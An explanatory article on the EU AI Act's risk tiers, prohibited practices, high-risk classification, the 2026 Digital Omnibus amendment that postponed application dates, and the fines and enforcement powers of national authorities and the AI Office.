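# The EU AI Act's risk tiers and application dates

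## How does the AI Act sort AI by risk?

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended it and entered into force on 27 July 2026. The Act covers AI systems, which it defines as machine-based systems that work with some autonomy and infer from their input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. It bans a few practices, imposes heavy duties on a longer list of uses, requires disclosure in some situations and places no such requirements on most AI.

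Much of this is modelled on EU product-safety law. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) explained that the rules for high-risk AI build on the New Legislative Framework, the common EU approach to products such as lifts, toys and medical devices. Under that approach, a manufacturer checks a product against legal requirements before the first sale, in some cases with an outside body, then attaches the CE marking and can sell it across the EU. Authorities inspect products once they are on the market.

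The Act puts most of its duties on the provider, the person or organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. The deployer, who uses a system under their own authority in a professional activity, has fewer duties. A bank that uses a system to score borrowers is a deployer. Most provider duties begin with "placing on the market", when a provider first makes a system available in the EU. Because the check comes before the sale, it depends largely on the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documentation.

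The European Commission, the EU's executive, shows the risk tiers on its *AI Act* page as a pyramid with four levels: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or no risk. Other sources count differently. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) finds three levels, while *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) lists five categories. The legal text itself contains separate sets of rules, each with its own conditions, and more than one set can apply to the same system. For example, a high-risk system that converses with people is also subject to the transparency duties of Article 50. Bird & Bird's *The AI Act Primarily Regulates High-Risk AI Systems* counts 30 articles on high-risk systems, one on prohibited systems and one on transparency.

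### Prohibited practices

Article 5 bans the following:

- manipulation or deception that distorts behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm (point a);
- exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, such as age or disability, with the same effect (b);
- social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment (c);
- prediction of a person's criminal offending from profiling or personality traits alone (d);
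- untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases (e);
- emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons (f);
- biometric categorisation to deduce protected characteristics such as religion or sexual orientation (g);
- real-time remote biometric identification by police in publicly accessible places, outside narrow exceptions (h);
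- realistic intimate material of an identifiable person without consent (ba);
- child sexual abuse material (bb).

The Commission counts nine prohibited practices because it treats the last two, which the 2026 amendment added, as one. The bans on those two have applied since 2 December 2026.

The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the official wording of point (ba), which covers images, video, audio and similar material showing a person's intimate parts or the person in sexually explicit activities. Consent must be explicit and specific to that particular generation or manipulation. Point (ba) does not cover edits that leave the exposure and the sexual content unchanged, such as a new background. Point (bb) takes its definition from the EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse and allows for defences under national law, for instance when police investigate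 a crime or testers check a system's safeguards.

A provider breaches either ban by marketing a system intended to make such material. Whatever the system's intended purpose, a provider also breaches the ban if the system's design, training or features make the material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse. The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) give examples of safeguards, such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering outputs and detecting abuse. Measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A deployer breaches the bans only by using a system in order to make the material,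 so a deployer whose system produces it by accident does not breach Article 5.

This departs from the Act's usual reliance on intended purpose. A general image generator sold for advertising or illustration can become unlawful to sell because of what its users can reliably produce with it. It is still unclear how much protection counts as adequate, particularly for open-source systems, whose providers lose control of them after release.

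### Two routes to high-risk status

High-risk systems are lawful, but only if they meet the requirements of the Act's Chapter III. Article 6 offers two routes into the tier.

Under the product route in Article 6(1), a system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a safety component of a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, or be such a product itself, and the product must require a third-party conformity assessment. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) stresses that a system does not become high-risk merely because the product falls under one of those laws. Only a few articles of the Act apply directly to products in Section B of Annex I, and the laws for those sectors are to incorporate the high-risk requirements later.

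The 2026 amendment narrowed the term "safety component". The European Parliament and Council wrote that the old definition could extend the high-risk tier further than the risk justified. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property. Systems that serve solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance, efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control are excluded. However, a system whose failure would endanger health and safety still qualifies, whatever its purpose, so the amendment excludes fewer systems than this list suggests. For example, software that assigns lift cars to floors to shorten waiting times would normally be excluded, but it would qualify if a fault in it could send a car moving with the doors open.

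The listed-use route, in Article 6(2), covers stand-alone systems through Annex III, which names eight areas and specific uses within each.

| Area | Examples of listed uses |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Remote identification, emotion recognition |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in road traffic, water, gas and electricity |
| Education | Admissions, grading, detecting cheating |
| Employment | Recruitment, promotion, dismissal, monitoring of workers |
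| Essential services | Public benefits, credit scoring, life and health insurance, emergency calls |
| Law enforcement | Polygraphs, reliability of evidence, risk of reoffending |
| Migration and borders | Risk assessment, examination of asylum and visa applications |
| Justice and democracy | Assistance to judges, influencing elections |

The list is exhaustive, so a school's timetabling software is not high-risk just because the list mentions education. The Commission can add uses to it by delegated act.

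Article 6(3) exempts some systems that match a listed use. The provider must show that the system does at least one of four things: performing a narrow procedural task; improving the result of a completed human activity; detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it; or doing preparatory work for an assessment. A system that profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of a person such as performance at work or reliability, always stays high-risk.

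Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify. They must document their reasoning before placing the system on the market and register the system in an EU database. The 2026 amendment reduced the information they must register but kept the duty to register. Authorities can ask for the assessment and reclassify a system.

### What high-risk status requires

Articles 9 to 15 contain the technical requirements. The provider must run a risk-management process throughout the system's life that covers its intended purpose and foreseeable misuse (Article 9). Training and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and the provider must check them for bias (Article 10). A new Article 4a lets providers process sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnicity, for this check if synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. Technical documentation must show that the system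 complies (Article 11), and smaller firms can use a simplified form. The system must log events automatically (Article 12) and come with instructions that explain its capabilities and limits (Article 13). Its design must allow people to oversee it, override its output and stop it (Article 14), and it must achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15).

A conformity assessment establishes all this before the system is sold. Providers carry out the assessment themselves for most Annex III systems. Some biometric systems require an independent certifier, called a notified body, chiefly when the provider has not fully applied harmonised standards. These are European technical standards, and systems that follow them are presumed to comply. For products in Section A of Annex I, the AI requirements become part of the assessment that product law already requires. The provider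 then signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking. Providers of Annex III systems generally also register them.

Deployers must follow the instructions, assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Deployers of Annex III systems that make or assist decisions about people must inform those people. Public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and deployers of systems for credit scoring or for life and health insurance must also assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. These duties start in December 2027 for Annex III systems and in August 2028 for Annex I systems.

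### Transparency duties and the remainder

Article 50 applies in particular situations, whatever the system's risk tier. Providers of chatbots and other systems that interact with people must make sure users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable way. Deployers must disclose deepfakes, tell people when an emotion-recognition or biometric-categorisation system is being used on them, and label AI-written text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The text needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Celebrating the AI Act delay?*, reminded small businesses that postponing the high-risk rules had not stopped Article 50 from taking effect in August 2026.

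For everything else, from spam filters to warehouse stock forecasting, the Act only encourages voluntary codes of conduct. Providers and deployers of these systems still have a general duty under Article 4 to support AI literacy among their staff, though since the amendment they need not guarantee any particular level of it. Data protection, consumer and anti-discrimination law also still apply.

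### A CV-sorting tool, test by test

A recruiter might use a tool that compares incoming CVs with the job description and lists the five best candidates. The tool is an AI system because it infers a ranking from its input. Ranking CVs is not a prohibited practice, although a version that also inferred candidates' emotions from video interviews would probably fall under the ban on emotion recognition in the workplace. The tool is not a safety component of a product such as a lift or a medical device, so the product route does not apply.

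Annex III applies because its point 4(a) covers systems for recruitment or selection, including those that analyse and filter applications or evaluate candidates. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give an almost identical tool as an example, including the "top 5". Annex III still applies even though the recruiter may overrule the list, because the ranking is a primary input to the decision.

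The Article 6(3) exemption does not apply, for two reasons. Scoring and ranking involve a judgement about the candidate, which goes beyond a procedural or preparatory task. The tool also profiles people, since it evaluates their suitability from personal data, and profiling alone would rule out the exemption. The tool is therefore high-risk. The provider can carry out the conformity assessment without a notified body, and the employer must tell applicants that it uses the tool. If the tool also interviews candidates through a chatbot, Article 50 applies as well.

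Without the ranking, the tool only extracts names, degrees and dates from the CVs and files them in a database that recruiters search themselves. The draft guidelines treat such a system as exempt because it has no material effect on who gets the job. The draft calls this a narrow procedural task but cites point (d), which concerns preparatory tasks; the final version will presumably correct this. The tool still falls within a listed use, so its provider must document the assessment that it is exempt and register the system. Adding a "best match" score to the search results would make the tool high-risk again.

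If job seekers instead use the software to tailor their own CVs to a vacancy, and only they see the suggestions, the European Commission places it outside point 4(a), so it needs no exemption or registration.

### How real systems fall into the tiers

The Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated that only 10% of all AI systems would fall into the high-risk tier, according to Voss (2022) in *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act*. Voss, a member of the European Parliament, doubted the figure because the draft law defined high risk so broadly.

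*AI Act* (2023), a study by the German AI initiative appliedAI, classified a sample of company systems under the drafts then in negotiation. The sample contained 106 systems, according to the appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* (2024). The study classified 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk but could not settle the remaining 40%, so the high-risk share of the sample could be anywhere from 18% to 58%. One system might have been illegal. The unclear cases were concentrated in critical infrastructure, employment, law enforcement and product safety.

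These figures are out of date, and are better evidence of how hard the drafts of the Act were to apply than of how many systems are high-risk today. The classification did not take into account the Article 6(3) exemption, which would have moved some systems to a lower risk tier. The appliedAI Institute also notes that its data are skewed towards industry and Germany.

A newer study by the same institute, *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, covered 628 German AI startups. Of the 559 it could classify, 25.4% were high-risk, 26.3% had transparency duties, 48.3% were low-risk and none did anything prohibited. The other 69, about 11% of the sample, remained unclear. That share is much smaller than in 2023, but the methods differ. The study classified each startup by its riskiest use, so a firm with one hiring tool and many harmless products counts as high-risk. The result is therefore a better guide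 to how many companies will face the high-risk rules than to the share of AI systems those rules cover.

Providers must fit their own products into categories that Parliament, the Council and the Commission set in the abstract. *Self-Service or Not?* (2026), a study of industry practitioners, calls this classification "far from straightforward" and points out that earlier work had not tested how people without legal training manage it.

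The Commission's guidelines are meant to help classify high-risk AI systems. According to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), they were due by 2 February 2026, but the Commission published only a draft, on 19 May. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but market surveillance authorities will probably still start from them.

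The guidelines address three points that the Act leaves fairly open. First, adding a human reviewer does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk tier. Second, splitting a system into modules does not do so either, because the European Commission assesses components, including linked AI agents, as one system when they jointly influence a decision about a person. Third, if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing suggests otherwise. If the provider has properly excluded such uses and a customer uses the system for recruitment anyway, the customer takes on the provider's duties under Article 25.

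All of these tests apply to AI systems. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. It defines them as models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many different systems. Because such a model has no single use by which to rank it, its provider has a set of duties regardless of how customers use it, and further duties if the model has "systemic risk", a status that depends on its capabilities. A system built on the model still goes through the ordinary tests, so the same language model can be used in a high-risk CV-ranking tool and in a recipe assistant that has no requirements beyond Article 50.

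## When does each part apply, and why did the dates move?

A CV-ranking tool is on the Annex III list, but its provider does not have to meet the high-risk requirements until 2 December 2027. The 2026 amendment postponed that date from 2 August 2026.

Article 113 contains the general timetable, and Article 111 covers systems and models that were already on the market. Article 57 adds a deadline for regulatory sandboxes, which are schemes for testing new AI systems under an authority's supervision. In the table, the general timetable's original dates come from the 2024 wording in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*, and its current dates come from the consolidated law in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

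| What applies | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Entry into force | 1 August 2024 | Unchanged |
| First eight bans, AI literacy | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for new general-purpose AI models, governance, notified bodies, most penalty rules | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| General application date, including transparency duties and fines on model providers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
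| Machine-readable marking by generative systems marketed before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Bans on non-consensual intimate material and child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| At least one sandbox in operation at national level | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| General-purpose AI models marketed before 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
| Annex III systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
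| Annex I systems | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | Unchanged |
| Older components of the EU's large border, visa and police databases | 31 December 2030 | Unchanged |

The Act was originally due to apply in full by 2 August 2027. Two deadlines still fall on that day, one for older general-purpose models and one for national sandboxes.

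The amendment postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which classify high-risk systems and set out the requirements and duties that apply to them. Section 5, on conformity assessment and registration, has formally applied since August 2026. It has had little practical effect so far because the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply yet.

### Systems already on the market

High-risk systems placed on the market before their rules start are largely exempt. Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to their operators, including providers and deployers, only if the design changes significantly after the start date. The bans in Article 5 apply regardless of a system's age.

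According to the amendment's recitals, the exemption applies to the "type and model" of a system. Once a provider has lawfully put one unit on the EU market, it can supply more units of the same type and model without new certification, as long as the design stays the same. A firm that first sells its CV-ranking tool in November 2027 could therefore still sell it to new customers in 2029 without a conformity assessment, while a competitor that launches an equivalent tool in January 2028 would need one.

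The amendment also widened this exemption. The cut-off was originally 2 August 2026, but it is now the date the high-risk rules start to apply. Annex III systems therefore qualify if they launch before December 2027, and Annex I systems if they launch before August 2028. This gives providers a reason to launch before the cut-off.

How long the exemption lasts depends on what counts as a significant change. Recital 177 of the original Act equates it with a "substantial modification", which means a change that the provider did not plan for in the initial conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. This definition fits older systems poorly because they never had such an assessment. It is also harder to apply to software that its provider updates every few weeks than to a machine. A bug fix should not end the exemption. Replacing the language model inside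 a recruitment tool might well end it, but neither the Act nor the amendment settles this.

Systems intended for public authorities lose the exemption on 2 August 2030, even if nobody has changed them. A copy of *Article 111* from before the amendment already contains that date.

Generative systems had a much shorter transition. Providers with systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had four months, until 2 December, to start marking the systems' output in a machine-readable way. Providers of newer systems had to do so from the start. The extra time covered only this marking duty in Article 50(2), so the duties to disclose chatbots and label deepfakes applied to both old and new systems from August.

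### How the amendment came about

The high-risk requirements are general. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for instance, but gives no figure. Providers were counting on harmonised standards for the detail. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to write these standards by April 2025. According to the European Parliament's research service, the two bodies missed that deadline and then an extended one in August 2025.

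Many national governments also missed the 2 August 2025 deadline to designate the authorities responsible for the Act. Hanane Taidi, head of the TIC Council, which represents testing and certification companies, told Euronews (2025) that until those authorities existed, no certifier could obtain notified status and "the system cannot fully function".

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which would have tied the high-risk dates to the availability of standards and other support. The rules would have applied to Annex III systems six months after the Commission decided that enough support was in place, and to Annex I systems twelve months after that decision. Without a decision, they would have applied on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

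Under that plan, a company might have learned its deadline only six months in advance. Parliament wanted fixed dates and adopted that position in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, as reported in the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. On 7 May, negotiators for Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, agreed to make the Commission's two latest possible dates the only dates. Companies gained certainty and the longest delay the Commission had proposed, but the timetable no longer depends on whether the standards are ready.

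Parliament gave its final approval on 16 June, with 423 votes in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions, according to its press release. That was much less support than in March. The Council approved it on 29 June, and the amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the Annex III rules would have started.

### AI literacy and machinery

The change to the AI literacy duty is also easy to misread. AI literacy means the skills and knowledge people need to use AI sensibly and recognise its risks. The original Article 4 required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level" of it among their staff. The Commission proposed dropping this duty and having itself and the member states encourage literacy instead, so summaries based on the proposal can give the impression that companies no longer have to do anything.

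The final text keeps the duty in a weaker form. Providers and deployers "shall take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate AI systems on their behalf. They must consider those people's knowledge and experience, the setting in which they will use the system, and the people it will affect. Under Article 4, a bank must take some measures but need not guarantee a result, so one that trains its loan officers to question credit scores complies even if one of them learns little from the course. The legislators justified the change by citing the burden on smaller firms, and the Commission must now publish practical examples of how to comply.

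The second change moved machinery from Section A to Section B of Annex I. For example, an industrial robot might have an AI component that stops the arm when a person comes too close. Under the original Act, its provider would have had to meet the high-risk requirements directly. Now the EU's Machinery Regulation governs the robot, just as sectoral law governs other Section B products. The Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect Articles 8 to 15 of the Act and the Act's rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. These additions must apply by 2 August 2028, the same day as the rules for other Annex I systems.

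The aim was to spare manufacturers two overlapping sets of rules. However, the list of provisions to carry over leaves out Article 26, which includes the employer's duty to tell workers about a high-risk system, so the Commission does not have to reproduce that duty for machinery.

Other products in Section A, such as medical devices and toys, stay under the Act. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where the laws specific to these products already provide equivalent protection, so that the overlapping AI requirements can be limited.

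### Was the delay justified?

The legislators mainly argued that applying the high-risk rules in August 2026, without standards, guidance and national authorities in place, risked raising costs by more than keeping the date could justify. The two members who steered the amendment through Parliament described it differently. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, told entrepreneurs that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act" and cutting red tape. Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal, said the aim was legal certainty, with the Act's structure left intact.

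Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, questioned part of this reasoning in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*. She wrote that standards are voluntary and that a provider can show compliance in other ways. She considered the member states' delays the more substantial factor, because the Act cannot work without national enforcement structures.

She is right about the law, but the practical problem differs between systems. Most Annex III providers assess their own products, so they could have complied without a notified body. They did lack an agreed benchmark, and working out alone what "appropriate" accuracy means is expensive, particularly for a small firm. Missing authorities are a harder obstacle for medical devices and other products that need an outside certifier, because a certifier cannot take on the work until an authority has designated it.

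Civil society groups opposed the whole amendment. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* summarises a joint analysis with European Digital Rights, Amnesty International, Access Now and others. The groups argue that the Commission should have finished the standards and funded enforcement instead of reopening a law whose main safeguards had not yet started to apply. People assessed by AI systems at work, in schools or at the border will now wait longer for protection. The groups also object that the Commission did not carry out a proper impact assessment, and that the public database will contain less information about exempted systems.

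The objection that the delay reduces protection is valid, although data protection and anti-discrimination law still apply. For some systems, the loss will last well beyond 2027 because of the "type and model" rule. On registration, the groups acknowledge that the final deal was better than the proposal, which would have abolished the duty for exempted systems altogether.

They warn that machinery law was not designed to address AI in machines that can also set the pace of work, allocate tasks and monitor workers. But Annex III lists monitoring workers' performance and allocating tasks according to their behaviour, so a system built for those purposes should remain under the Act even inside a machine. The gap is more likely to affect safety components, because of the missing duty to inform workers.

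The groups also fear that companies will treat the period before a law applies as a second chance to weaken it. That fear may be reasonable. The Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank, notes that a wider Commission "digital fitness check", which will look at the combined effect of EU digital laws, is planned for early 2027, before any of the high-risk rules start.

Other critics think the amendment changed too little. The law firm Noerr, in *Digital Omnibus* (2026), judged that the May deal fell short of its stated aim of promoting innovation. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo makes this case most fully in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026). She considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and says new dates do not fix the Act's problems, which lie in its design.

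Her example is the standards, which are meant to work across fields as different as healthcare, policing and education. She doubts that one text can be useful in all of them. Few notified bodies can assess a product under several EU laws at once. She thinks sandboxes offer companies too little in return for close scrutiny, because participants who follow the agreed plan in good faith avoid administrative fines but remain liable for any harm they cause. A firm that could not comply because a standard was missing may still not have that standard by the new deadline.

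Raposo's description of the changes as "more cosmetic than real" is too harsh for products. The narrower definition of a safety component takes some systems out of the high-risk tier. Certifiers can use a single application to qualify under both the Act and product law. Those that already assess products may, on certain conditions, also assess the AI in them if they apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028. Her criticism fits Annex III better, because a provider of hiring or credit-scoring software must still meet almost the same requirements, but later. The amendment does little to lighten those requirements beyond simplifying some paperwork for smaller firms.

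She and the civil society groups want opposite things from the law, but they agree that a later deadline helps little unless someone finishes the work that was missing in 2025.

### Where the standards stand

One harmonised standard for the Act, EN 18286, was in place by December 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July as the first standard written to support the Act. It describes a quality management system, meaning the internal procedures a provider uses to control matters such as design, testing and data management. According to Digital Policy Alert, the standard took legal effect on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal.

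BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) links EN 18286 to Article 17, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have quality management procedures. A provider that follows the standard can presume that its procedures comply, but must still show by other means that its training data are representative and its system is accurate enough. As of October, the Parliament's research service listed the remaining standards as in development. The Commission had not requested any for general-purpose AI models. It refers providers of those models to a code of practice, but following the code does not give them a presumption of compliance.

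The process for writing the standards has also drawn criticism. CEN and CENELEC are private associations, yet their standards will largely determine what compliance means in practice. On 27 November, the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

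Other support is due close to the new deadline. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is taking comments until 15 January 2027 on a draft template for fundamental rights impact assessments. Guidance on monitoring systems after sale is due by 2 September 2027, which leaves Annex III providers three months to use it before the deadline.

If the remaining standards are late again, the Commission can adopt "common specifications", technical rules of its own that give the same presumption of compliance. If it doesn't, providers will have to show compliance directly against the Act's general wording from 2 December 2027. The Commission cannot postpone that date by itself, so a further delay would require another amendment.

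## Who enforces the Act, and how large are the fines?

Article 99 sets maximum fines for breaches of the rules on AI systems, and Article 101 sets a separate maximum for providers of general-purpose AI models. Each maximum combines a fixed amount with a share of the offender's total worldwide turnover in the previous financial year. *Chapter XII Penalties* on artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces Article 99 as amended.

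| Breach | Fixed amount | Share of turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | €35 million | 7% |
| Most other duties, including those on high-risk systems and transparency | €15 million | 3% |
| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to an authority or notified body | €7.5 million | 1% |
| Breaches by providers of general-purpose AI models | €15 million | 3% |

Under Article 99, the maximum fine is the higher of the two figures for a large company and the lower one for a small or medium-sized enterprise (SME). Since the 2026 amendment, the lower figure also applies to small mid-caps (companies that have just outgrown SME status), but only for fines under Article 99(4) and (5). The higher figure still applies to small mid-caps that use a banned practice.

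The Act takes its definitions of SMEs and small mid-caps from Commission recommendations. An SME has fewer than 250 staff, and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. For small mid-caps, the limits are 750 staff, €150 million in turnover and €129 million on the balance sheet.

| Company | Banned practice | High-risk breach | Misleading information |
|---|---|---|---|
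| Large firm, €1 billion turnover | €70 million | €30 million | €10 million |
| Small mid-cap, €100 million turnover | €35 million | €3 million | €1 million |
| Small firm, €20 million turnover | €1.4 million | €600,000 | €200,000 |

For the large firm, the maximum is €70 million, because 7% of its turnover exceeds the fixed €35 million. For the small firm, the lower figure applies, so the maximum is 7% of turnover, or €1.4 million. For the small mid-cap, 7% is €7 million, but the higher figure applies to banned practices, so it could be fined up to €35 million, over a third of its annual turnover. The amendment cut the small mid-cap's maximum for a high-risk breach from €15 million to €3 million.

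A firm with a turnover of €50 million therefore faces a maximum fine of €3.5 million for a banned practice while it is an SME, and €35 million once it has hired enough people to lose that status.

*Article 101*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, sets no such lower maximum for small model providers. A startup with a turnover of €20 million that releases a general-purpose model could in theory face a fine of €15 million. A fine of that size is unlikely because the Commission must keep fines proportionate. The Commission can also fine a model provider only for an intentional or negligent breach.

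All these figures are maximums. Under Article 99, authorities must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and how many people it affected. They also consider intent, any profit the company made, and whether it cooperated or reported the breach itself. They must also take into account any fine another authority has already imposed for the same conduct.

Article 99(4) does not list some duties, including AI literacy and the fundamental rights impact assessment. Member states must still provide penalties for breaching these duties, but the penalties may be warnings or other non-monetary measures, so the consequences can differ between countries.

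Each member state also decides how far its authorities may fine public bodies. For the EU's own institutions, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 100* caps fines at €1.5 million for prohibited practices and €750,000 for other breaches. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in those institutions, imposes these fines. The money goes into the EU's general budget, so the financial deterrent is weak.

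### Who supervises what

Member states designate market surveillance authorities to check products on sale, and these authorities supervise most AI systems. Depending on the country, either the authorities or the courts impose fines.

The AI Office, a body within the Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models. Under Article 75 as amended, it is also the only supervisor of two groups of AI systems:

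- systems built on a general-purpose AI model, if the same company or corporate group developed both the model and the system;
- systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine, or are one themselves. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries, reserves this label for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

A chatbot that a model developer runs on its own model belongs to the first group. However, four kinds of system in that group stay with national authorities:

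- systems related to products under the laws in Annex I;
- systems for critical infrastructure;
- systems that police, border authorities or financial institutions provide, in so far as Article 74(6) covers them;
- systems for the administration of justice.

The exceptions do not extend to AI in very large platforms.

The AI Office supervises the providers of these systems, but it supervises deployers only if they belong to the same group as the provider. If a startup builds a CV-ranking tool on another company's language model, a national authority supervises both the startup and the employers that use the tool. If the model's developer builds and sells the tool, the AI Office supervises the developer, while the national authority still supervises the employers. A rejected applicant may not know whether the provider or the employer made the mistake, or which authority to complain to.

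The European Parliament and Council added some links between national authorities and the AI Office. A national authority with good reason to suspect a breach can ask the AI Office to examine a system. The AI Office must reply within four months and give reasons if it declines to act. It must also notify the national authority before it takes a system off that country's market. Under the amendment, the AI Office is to receive adequate resources, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the money depends on later budget decisions.

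### Powers over models

The AI Office can start with an informal "structured dialogue" with a model provider or go straight to a request for information, which the provider must answer. *Article 91* requires the request to state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for false or incomplete answers.

The AI Office can evaluate the model if the replies are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, for instance after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Article 92 allows the European Commission to appoint outside experts and to request access to the model through programming interfaces or to its source code.

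The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows this access to include the model's weights (the numerical values it learned in training) and the infrastructure that hosts the model. Evaluators can receive every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logs of the evaluators' activity, which would reveal how they test the model.

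Under Article 93, the European Commission can request that a provider meet the duties that apply to all general-purpose models, or that it restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can also request measures to reduce that risk. A provider that does not comply with a request can face a fine. Providers of models with systemic risk can offer commitments instead, which the Commission can make binding before closing the matter.

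The Commission can fine a provider only after formal proceedings, in which it sends the provider its preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. It must normally impose any fine within five years of the breach, but each information request restarts that period, up to a usual limit of ten years. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

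In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, without waiting for proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage, and a breach must seem likely at first sight.

Article 101 also mentions periodic penalty payments, which build up for as long as a company fails to comply, but it sets no rate for them.

### Powers over systems

When the AI Office supervises AI systems, it has the powers of a market surveillance authority under Articles 75 to 75d. A company can decline to answer a "simple request" for information about a system, but any answer it gives must be correct. If the AI Office makes the request by formal decision, the company must answer.

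The AI Office can also order a company to give access to a system, explain how it works and preserve relevant data. Its officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, but must first get a judge's permission where national law requires it. Articles 91 to 93 give the AI Office no such right to search a model provider's premises.

The AI Office can open an investigation once it has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach. The company can offer commitments, and the AI Office can make them binding and end the case. It can reopen the case if the company breaks its commitments, the facts change or the information it relied on was misleading. If commitments don't end the case, the AI Office sends the company preliminary findings. If it still finds a breach, it adopts a decision that can order the company to comply by a set date and impose a fine.

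The amounts come from Article 99, but Article 75c lets the AI Office fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaching any applicable provision, including those that Article 99(4) leaves out. A developer that neglects AI literacy among the staff who run its chatbot could therefore face a fine of that size, while a company under national supervision might receive only a warning. The maximum fine for a misleading answer is 3% of turnover if the question concerned a model but 1% if it concerned a system.

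The AI Office can impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover for each day that the company, for example, refuses an inspection or ignores a decision. For a company with a turnover of €1 billion, that is about €137,000 a day. At that rate, the payments would take 219 days to reach 3% of annual turnover, so they put less pressure on a company than the fine itself, at least in the first months. The AI Office can also recover the costs of its investigation from a company that broke the rules, and it must publish its decisions with the company's name.

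### Enforcement so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules on models. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, described earlier supervision as "very cooperative" and interpreted the requests as a sign that the AI Office now expects providers to have finished preparing. By Mätzler's account, providers should already have checked whether their models count as general-purpose or pose systemic risk, written the documentation, and either signed the code of practice or found another way to comply.

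The requests were titled "Simple request for information". In a request about an AI system, that wording would make an answer voluntary, but Article 91 does not provide for voluntary answers, and a model provider that fails to answer risks a fine.

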